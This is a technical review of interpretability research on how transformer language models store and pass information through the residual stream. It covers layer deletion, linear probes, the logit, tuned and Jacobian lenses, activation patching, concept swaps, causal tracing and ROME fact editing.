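Deleting one layer from a trained model usually doesn't break it, which suggests that later layers don't depend mainly on what the layer just below them wrote. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) deleted single layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The first layer was again essential, and the order of the last two layers was also essential in the Pythia models. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

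When researchers delete layer 20, layer 21 receives the vector that layer 20 would have received. Layer 21 still works reasonably well, so that earlier vector must contain much of what it needs, in a form it can use. This is good evidence that the form of the stream's contents changes slowly between layers. It isn't evidence that any particular write lasts to the final layer, because the deleted layer may have contributed little, or later layers may have compensated.

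Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections make a model behave like an ensemble of shallow networks, as Veit and colleagues had proposed for image models. Csordás and colleagues' results fit this for the upper layers. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what later layers wrote, but it still affected the prediction. Much of what these layers write apparently only has to last until the unembedding.

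Garcia (2026) warns in *No Free Swap* that different tests of whether layers are interchangeable can give different results. Overwriting one layer's weights with another's tests whether the second layer can replace the first, whereas exchanging two layers tests whether their order matters. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the middle layers could replace one another with little change in the output, but the first and last could not. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests led to different choices of layers to remove, and removing those chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked about equally well for choosing layers to remove.

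Robustness also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that some removals sharply reduced performance on maths and code generation. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with parts removed could often still pick the right answer from a list but no longer produced it without being shown the options. Small errors add up over a long answer. If each token has a 95% chance of matching the original model's choice, the chance that 100 tokens all match is about 0.6%. Many of the differences would be harmless, but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation, so a model can match the original on most tokens and still have lost important information.

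### The current token and the next one

The current token's embedding is the first information in the residual stream at each position, and it can interfere with prediction because the model is trained to predict the next token. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that the residual connection causes this conflict by carrying the current token into later layers.

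A token's embedding can interfere with predicting the next token if it stays in the stream. This is easiest to see in models such as Gemma 2, which use the same table of vectors for embedding and unembedding. If the embedding of "musical" stays unchanged, it raises the score of "musical" as the next word, but texts rarely repeat a word immediately. Lys and colleagues used a lens to decode the residual vectors of Gemma-2-2B at every layer on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the lower layers, the decoded word was usually the current token. Only from around layer 17 of 26 did it match the next token more often. In one example, the vector at "musical" decoded to "musical" up to layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar transition at different depths.

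A model can't discard the current token at the first layer, because it often helps predict the next token and may matter at later positions too. In "dogs often", the column for "dogs" has to keep the plural until attention has copied it to "often". Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the model at earlier tokens had very little effect on later ones. By that depth, attention seems to have copied most of the needed information from earlier columns, so each column can be used mainly for its own prediction. This would explain why information about the current token lasts into such late layers, although the evidence comes from different models.

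Lys and colleagues also tried to reduce the conflict by multiplying the residual path by a factor below 1 at chosen layers, in GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters. Removing the path completely made training worse, as in the experiments on skipless models. Weakening it only at the first layer improved the validation loss. When the model learned where to weaken the path, it did so at the last layer, and its scores on four benchmarks were 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the standard model's. These gains are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. They are consistent with the current token interfering with the prediction, but scaling the path also scales the direct gradient by the same factor, so a change in training could account for part of the improvement.

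## Information that can be read and information the model uses

Researchers can decode a residual vector to find out what information is readable from it. To find out whether the model uses that information, they have to change the vector and observe the effect on the model. Both methods can give misleading results.

### What a probe shows

For a property with two values, such as whether a subject is plural, a linear probe computes

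$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where h is a residual vector, w is a direction, b is a number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect vectors from one layer and token position for prompts with known answers, fit w and b to some of them, and test the probe on the rest. The language model has no part in choosing w, so even a perfect probe doesn't show that any later sublayer responds to that direction.

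A probe can also do well by memorising. With 4,096 numbers per vector, it can usually fit even random labels on a few hundred examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. If the real probe scores 97% and the control probe 90%, the 97% is weak evidence about the representation. A control score of 60% would make that evidence much stronger.

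Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that a probe has learned a property correlated with the intended one. If every plural subject in the data follows "these", a probe for subject number may have learned to detect "these". Testing it on phrases such as "the friend of these dogs", where the subject is singular, would expose the mistake.

A removal test takes away the component of the vector along w:

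$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The probe then gives the same result for every prompt. If the model's answers don't change, it didn't need the component along w, though it may have another copy of the information in a different direction. If they do change, something along w affects the answers, but it could be the presence of the word "these" rather than the number of the subject.

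### An answer the model doesn't give

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found that a probe could read the right answer far more often than models gave it. They asked yes-or-no questions about short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave the answer the story supports on only 35% to 52.5% of 80 questions. A linear probe on the last token's residual vector got at least 96.9% right for every model, even though they had fitted it only to stories that agree with common sense.

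Two checks support this result. Probes with shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower. The choice of layer doesn't explain the result either, because the probe stayed above 91.9% at two layers chosen in advance.

The evidence that the models use the direction is weaker. Ding and Zhang derived a direction from the differences between each question and a version with cause and effect swapped. Removing it near the top of Qwen2.5-7B cut the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But this direction captures anything that distinguishes the two versions, including word order, so removing it should make the outputs more alike whether or not it carries information about the answer. LEACE, a method that erases all linearly readable information about a label, cut the difference by only 22%.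 Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original label partly overlaps with the format of the question.

Changing only the component along this direction barely affected the yes-or-no answers. Replacing the whole vector with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The second result is less informative than it may seem, because near the top of a model the last token's vector largely determines the prediction.

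The answer is therefore readable in these models, but they often fail to use it for a yes-or-no question. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time on the ordinary yes-or-no question, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two options, A and B, each with an arrow from cause to effect. Whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on the task, so a failure on one task doesn't show that the model never uses it.

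### Three lenses

A lens needs no labelled examples, because it turns a whole vector into a ranking of vocabulary words. Here $h_\ell$ is a residual vector after layer ℓ, N is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix:

| Lens | Formula | Assumption about coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U N(h_\ell))$ | Every layer uses the same coordinates as the last |
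| Tuned lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U N(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell))$ | One learned translation per layer works for all prompts |
| Jacobian lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U N(J_\ell h_\ell))$ | The average effect of small changes gives a good enough translation |

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the layers above ℓ added nothing, which *U-Space* (2026) describes as approximating those layers by the identity. The approximation works well near the top of the model, but the lens misreads a feature at layer ℓ if a later layer moves it to a new direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

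Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, a more reliable version of the logit lens, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the lens's output would match the model's final prediction. Because of this training, the lens predicts the model's output well but is a poor guide to the intermediate steps.

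The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is newer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix is

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where L is the final layer, and the average runs over many prompts, over tokens t, and over the same or later tokens t′. The entries say how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ typically changes the final vectors from that token onwards. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the normalisation divides all the words' scores by the same number. The ranking therefore depends only on the dot product of $h_\ell$ with one fixed direction per word, its J-lens vector.

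Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could answer "red" after identifying the planet as Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers, and the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered those steps best and the tuned lens worst.

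In the early layers, the tuned lens used almost no information from the vector. Its matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

### Reading through the backward path

To fit a J-lens, researchers run the backward pass used in training, but start from one entry of the final residual vector instead of the loss, record the gradient at every layer, and leave the weights unchanged. A full Jacobian takes d such passes per prompt, one for each entry. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which would take about 4.1 million passes for a model with d = 4,096, though software can run many at once. A J-lens fitted on just ten sequences already beat the other two lenses.

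For a single token, the Jacobian is the same product $(I+J_K)\cdots(I+J_{j+1})$ as in training. The logit lens keeps only the product's direct term, $I$. The J-lens also includes the average of the terms for routes through sublayers, and effects on later tokens.

The toy model shows the difference. Halfway through its layer, the vector at "often" is (0.8, 1, 0) after "dogs" and (−0.8, 1, 0) after "dog". The gradient of the final score for "bark" is (2.5, 2, 1) for "dogs", where the MLP neuron is active, and (0.5, 0, 1) for "dog", where it isn't. Averaging the two gives a J-lens vector of (1.5, 1, 1), ignoring effects on later tokens. These are the scores for "bark":

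| | "dogs often" | "dog often" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| J-lens | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Final score | 2 | −0.4 |

The J-lens comes much closer to the final score for "dogs" because it includes the neuron's average effect, but it misses slightly for "dog" because the neuron is inactive there. A tuned lens could match both final scores exactly because it is trained to match them.

Averaging also determines what the J-lens can find. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that for a direction v of length one,

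$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert=\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final vectors, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally far the opposite way in the rest, $\rho_c$ is zero, and the J-lens does not detect the direction, however much the model uses it. In four open models, J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions.

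The contrast between the J-lens as a measure of causes and the tuned lens as a measure of correlations isn't absolute. If residual vectors were normally distributed and determined the output by themselves, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix from an ordinary linear regression, by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this lemma to analyse the J-lens. Ostrow and colleagues object that real residual vectors are far from normally distributed, with a few enormous entries. Whether or not the lemma applies, an average over other prompts can't show that the model uses a direction on the current prompt.

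### Changing the vector

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a piece of information by ablation, steering or activation patching. Ablation removes a component or a whole vector, often by setting it to zero. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv. Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt. If the output changes as we would expect if the model used the information, the model probably does use it.

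Any of these edits can produce a vector that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text. In the toy model, the first number at "often" is always 0.8 or −0.8. Setting it to zero gives a vector that represents neither singular nor plural and makes the two verbs equally likely. Adding 10 raises the score for "bark" to 27, a value no real prompt produces. In a full-sized model, such an edit may activate neurons that normally stay off.

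Steering can also dilute the rest of the residual stream vector, as the stream's growth does in an unedited model. If the added vector is large, normalisation shrinks everything else, and this alone may change the output, whatever the added direction represents.

Patching avoids extreme values because the new value comes from a real run. But it can create impossible combinations, such as a singular subject in a vector that otherwise matches a plural one. A common check is to make an edit of the same size in a random direction and see whether the output changes as much. Smaller models seem to be more fragile. In Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for reading and editing with the J-lens, users can easily push them too far, and changing fewer layers gives better results.

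Even a clean edit may not show how the model uses the information. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) studies networks in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replaced the first module's message with its message from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, then asked where the football was. The second module outputs "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if it repeats an answer already contained in the message, and "hospital" only if it takes "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in its own memory.

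In a small language model with this design, 97% of the transplants led to the "hospital" type of answer. Cutting the channel would have shown only that the second module needed something from the first. Cutting can also miss information that the model uses. When He and Wu gave the modules a second route, setting the message to zero had little effect, but transplanting a message still changed the answer.

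### Swapping an intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar kind of test on the residual stream. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged "spider" for "ant". With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

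$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h'=h+V(\mathrm{swap}(c)-c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two weights that best reproduce h from the "spider" and "ant" vectors. If "spider" has a weight of 3 and "ant" has a weight of 0.2, the swap changes them to 0.2 and 3 and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With this swap applied at every token, the model answered "6". Since "ant" isn't the answer, later layers must have combined it with the model's stored information about legs.

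On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate for a random one from the same category produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "spider" partly contains "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly, because both kinds of swap should then start to work at the same depth.

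Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on choosing directions with the lens. They built a direction for each intermediate by averaging residual vectors over prompts that implied it. They then split this direction into two parts, a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights and a remainder. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-space part fixed in later layers as well, the success rate for the remainder fell to 6%.

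This is good evidence that the models use these representations. It is also evidence that different computations share them. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such relations, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because a number's J-lens vector is a poor match for the direction the model uses in calculations.

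Barez and colleagues regard the logit and tuned lenses as largely unsuitable for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-lens directions on multi-step questions changed the output about twice as much as removing directions from the other lenses, which suggests that the difference between the lenses is one of degree.

### What survives suppression

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is needed for by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply delete the answer. In the heaviest version of the edit, accuracy on the multi-step questions fell almost to zero.

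Sonnet 4.5 still scored at or near its usual level on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on judging sentiment and grammar, and on finding answers in a given passage. But its scores for translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its maths scores fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The model can read written steps back from the text, so it has less to store in its residual vectors.

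A model can use a readable representation for one task but not for another. When a model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was equally readable with the J-lens whichever task the researchers set. When they swapped it for "French", the model's answer to a question about a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used the J-lens representation only to answer the question, so it must have another way of keeping track of the language as it writes.

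Sometimes information doesn't appear in the J-lens readout until a task calls for it. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When it was asked how many characters a line had, it answered correctly, and numbers did appear. Changing those numbers changed the answer, but the same edit didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The J-lens can therefore miss information that the model is using at that moment.

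### Which layers, and how much

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, it shows concepts related to the task, and after that it mainly shows the next token. In Opus 4.5, on one arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the readout changed from 21 to 42 to 49 from earlier to later layers.

The noise in the early layers may partly come from the method. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a change in the distance between a layer and the lens's target can by itself change the readout. Another variant, the R-lens, changes only the rules for the backward pass and leaves the forward computation the same. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, describes these changes, such as treating the scale in RMSNorm as a constant. The R-lens reads early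 layers more cleanly, according to *U-Space*, so at least some of their content is readable with a better lens.

Gurnee and colleagues found a boundary 38% of the way through the model without using a lens. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In the early layers, the residual vector moved smoothly between the two. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something changes in the model at this depth, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers lack usable concepts.

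The J-space holds relatively little at once. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were active beyond what random directions would give, and they explained at most 10% of the variance. The number of separate ideas is smaller, since several words can belong to one idea. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of them across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet, so the readout probably reflected the category rather than a memory of each word.

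The share of variance is a poor measure of importance. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variance. The residual stream also contains a great deal that the J-lens doesn't show, so the figure of 10% isn't a limit on the stream as a whole.

These results don't establish that a concept persists in one direction. The J-lens has a different matrix at each layer, so "spider" can stay at the top of the ranking while its direction changes. Directions for the same word do seem to change across layers. The logit lens uses the final layer's coordinates at every layer, and the average cosine similarity between its vectors and the J-lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the depth, approaching one only in the last layers. The concepts stay readable with a suitable lens for each layer, which is a weaker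 finding than persistence in one direction. The swaps have the same limitation, because the researchers used a separate pair of vectors at each layer.

### Nanda's argument for a shared working memory

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's request. In it, he argues that some such memory was to be expected:

1. Large models can carry out several steps of reasoning in one forward pass, such as working out (3 + 4) × 2.
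2. The result of an early step, here 7, has to be somewhere in the activations until a later step needs it, and the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers.
3. Many parts of the model may produce or need the same concept, so it is efficient for them to share a direction for it at each layer, much as well-organised software has shared interfaces.
4. Models should therefore have a working memory in which intermediate results are stored as directions.

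The bottleneck proof supports the second step only in that the stream must carry whatever later layers need. It doesn't require a single direction or a format that many sublayers share. The argument for those rests on efficiency. In Nanda's example, a model looks up both basketball and Chicago when it processes "Michael Jordan", before it is clear which fact will matter, so a form that many later computations can read is useful. He accepts that other designs are possible, and that a concept with only one producer and one reader may have a private direction. His argument predicts results like the swap of "France" for "China", in which several computations responded to the same change.

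It's less obvious why these directions should be related to output words. Nanda's best guess is that most useful concepts sometimes have to appear in the model's output, so training would pull their directions towards those that make the corresponding words more likely. He expects the match to be rough, since many concepts have no single-token name.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 sequences of 128 tokens. They describe the core claims as replicated, but the results were mixed. Tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes worked, while tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to errors in the experiment or to a weaker model. Telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout, and swapping a concept the model was about to name had a weak effect.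 The layers fell into less distinct bands than in Sonnet 4.5.

The multi-step questions matter most here because they are Gurnee and colleagues' best evidence of use. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer a little, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple way. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, swapping the country also changes the answer directly, and the model needn't have taken two steps. The experiments on Claude are evidence against this explanation, because swapping the intermediate step had its effect earlier than swapping the answer did. The Qwen experiment couldn't rule it out. It confirms that the J-lens can read some intermediate concepts in another model, but provides less evidence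 about whether the model reasons with them.

Nanda still finds the original evidence convincing, especially the experiments with unspoken steps. His reservations are mostly about how precisely the J-lens captures the memory. He expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. He thinks these errors matter more for edits than for reading, because an edit also adds any error in the direction. He isn't convinced of all the finer claims about the J-space's structure, and doubts that they will all hold in other models. He also notes that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens, since versions limited to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

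### The failure on GPT-2

An independent researcher reported that the J-lens doesn't work on GPT-2. The test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own top prediction for the next token, in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million). The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

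Gurnee and colleagues found roughly this on Claude. In their comparison, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token prediction, and did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They designed it to find concepts the model might express at some point, which often aren't the next word. For example, a lens that shows "spider" when the next token is "8" scores badly on this test, even though it has found the kind of concept it was designed to find.

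The J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because its matrix includes effects on later tokens. But the matrix averages over all later positions, so there is no particular reason to expect it to predict the token at any one of them. The averages also depended on details of the fitting. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

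A lens can score well without producing informative output. When the researcher set 99% of the J-lens matrix to zero, the J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, even though it produced only nine different top words across 60 prompts, all of them common filler.

The method therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction. The effect of model size is unknown, because the GPT-2 test measured only whether this lens can read upcoming tokens. It didn't look for unspoken steps, or change any vectors to see which information GPT-2 uses. The lens can find an intermediate step in a model smaller than Claude, though. *J-Space* (2026) applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. This is a single example with no intervention,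 and Gemma 3 4B is about eleven times the size of GPT-2 medium. To separate the effect of size from that of method, researchers would have to give GPT-2 two-step questions that it can answer, then swap the intermediate step for a different one.

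## Which token and which layer hold a piece of information

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to get "Paris" into the residual vector at "is". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so some sublayer's weights must supply it, possibly at an earlier token first. Researchers have used activation patching and related edits to trace such facts from the weights, through the vectors at the subject's name (here "France"), to the last token. They agree fairly well about which tokens matter, but much less about which layers do.

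### Tracing a fact to the end of a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the steps are:

1. Run the model normally and record every residual vector. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually spoils the answer.
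3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one clean vector back at a single layer and token.

The vector's indirect effect is how much it raises the probability of the right answer o:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{noisy, one clean vector}}(o)-P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring just the vector at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring top-layer vectors at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there.

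Restoring a whole vector brings back everything in it, so the vector at the end of "Space Needle" might contain "Seattle", or only the name, which a later sublayer would use to look up the city. To find out which, Meng and colleagues restored vectors again while holding that token's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. The low layers therefore seem to carry the name, and MLPs in the middle layers seem to add facts about what it names.

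They went on to test this idea by changing weights. In their account, the second matrix of an MLP, W, works as a memory that turns a key k (the activations of the neurons) into a value v (the vector that the MLP adds to the stream). Their editing method, ROME, takes the key k\* at the subject's last token, searches for a value v\* that makes the model give a new answer, and sets

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

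Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The edit uses the matrix C, a summary of the keys that the layer usually receives, to disturb other memories as little as possible. If C is the identity, any key perpendicular to k\* gives the same value as before. On one standard test, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact gets from the subject's tokens to the last token. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

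Only attention moves information between tokens, so Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45% in lower layers.

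They also decoded the vectors at the subject's last token with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Decoding the average of the name's embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the model adds most of these associations as it runs. Switching off sublayers at that token showed that the associations came mainly from the early MLPs.

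Geva and colleagues concluded that recall takes three steps. First, early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name, before the model has processed the relation, which specifies the attribute to recall. Attention then passes the relation to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. The researchers observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

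The heads that extract an attribute often map subjects to attributes in their own weights, so the MLPs aren't the only weights that encode facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-based models depend more on attention. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) transplanted weights from fine-tuned models and found that some recall of newly learned facts takes place at the last token, in the MLPs and the attention output matrices. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the three-step account as canonical, with the refinement that several mechanisms contribute additively to the answer.

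### Where a fact is held and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that choice in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and its successor MEMIT changed facts successfully by editing layers 4 to 9. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

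These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from that last layer, where the edit must fail because no attention block follows the last MLP, so nothing it writes at the subject's token can reach the end of the prompt. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

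Sublayers add to a shared sum, so a fact can be easy to change at a layer that doesn't hold it. Suppose layers 16, 17 and 18 of a model each add 1 in the "Seattle" direction at the last token of "Space Needle", and layer 6 adds nothing. Tracing will identify layers 16 to 18. But an edit at layer 6 can write 10 in the "Paris" direction, which outweighs the 3 for "Seattle" when attention later reads the vector, even though the weights that hold the old fact haven't changed.

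Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact. Causal tracing shows which residual vectors carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. A successful edit shows that new weights at a layer can change the answer, but it is not evidence that the fact was there before the edit.

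An example from *KnowledgeDebugger* looks like an override of this kind. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", words connected with South Africa first appear in the logit lens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" is already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had changed the original memory, the new answer would probably appear at about the same depth as the old one.

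Tracing has been more useful for finding the right token than the right layer. On average, ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as tracing would suggest, but Hase and colleagues note that nobody had tested this for individual facts.

### The dispute in 2026

Most editing methods still use the original approach. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes the mainstream method as changing the second MLP matrix in early layers, using a key from the subject's last token. *Moir* (2026) chooses layers by tracing each model separately, and finds that instruction tuning can shift the peak layer. In Qwen3, it shifts from layer 8 to layer 14.

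Whether tracing helps choose the layer to edit seems to depend on the model. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) looked for the single layer that works best across a dataset. On a set of biographical facts, editing GPT-2 XL at that layer had an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.69 at the layer chosen by tracing and 0.89 when they picked the best layer for each fact. But *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both outcomes in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well at many layers with low tracing scores.

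The favourable results compare averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. A model's average trace may therefore point to a good range of layers to edit, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help with editing it. It isn't clear that a particular fact has a stable layer. KnowledgeDebugger's causal traces placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on the prompt's wording.

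### The handoff in Gemma 3 4B

It's easier to tell when a token's vector stops affecting an answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer that displays the grid of residual vectors and lets users decode or edit any of them. They tested it on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

One task gave the model five examples of countries with their capitals and then a question such as "Q: Russia / A:". Zahedi and colleagues replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding vector from the same prompt about Japan, one layer at a time. Replacing it at layers up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow" because the later tokens already held the information needed for it. They call this boundary between layers the handoff. Tokens added later could still use the country's vector at the lower layers.

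They also tried a smaller edit that swaps only the part of the vector along a word's direction. For an old word with direction $d_o$ and a new word with direction $d_n$, both of length one, the edit is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d_o)\,d_o+s\,|h\cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

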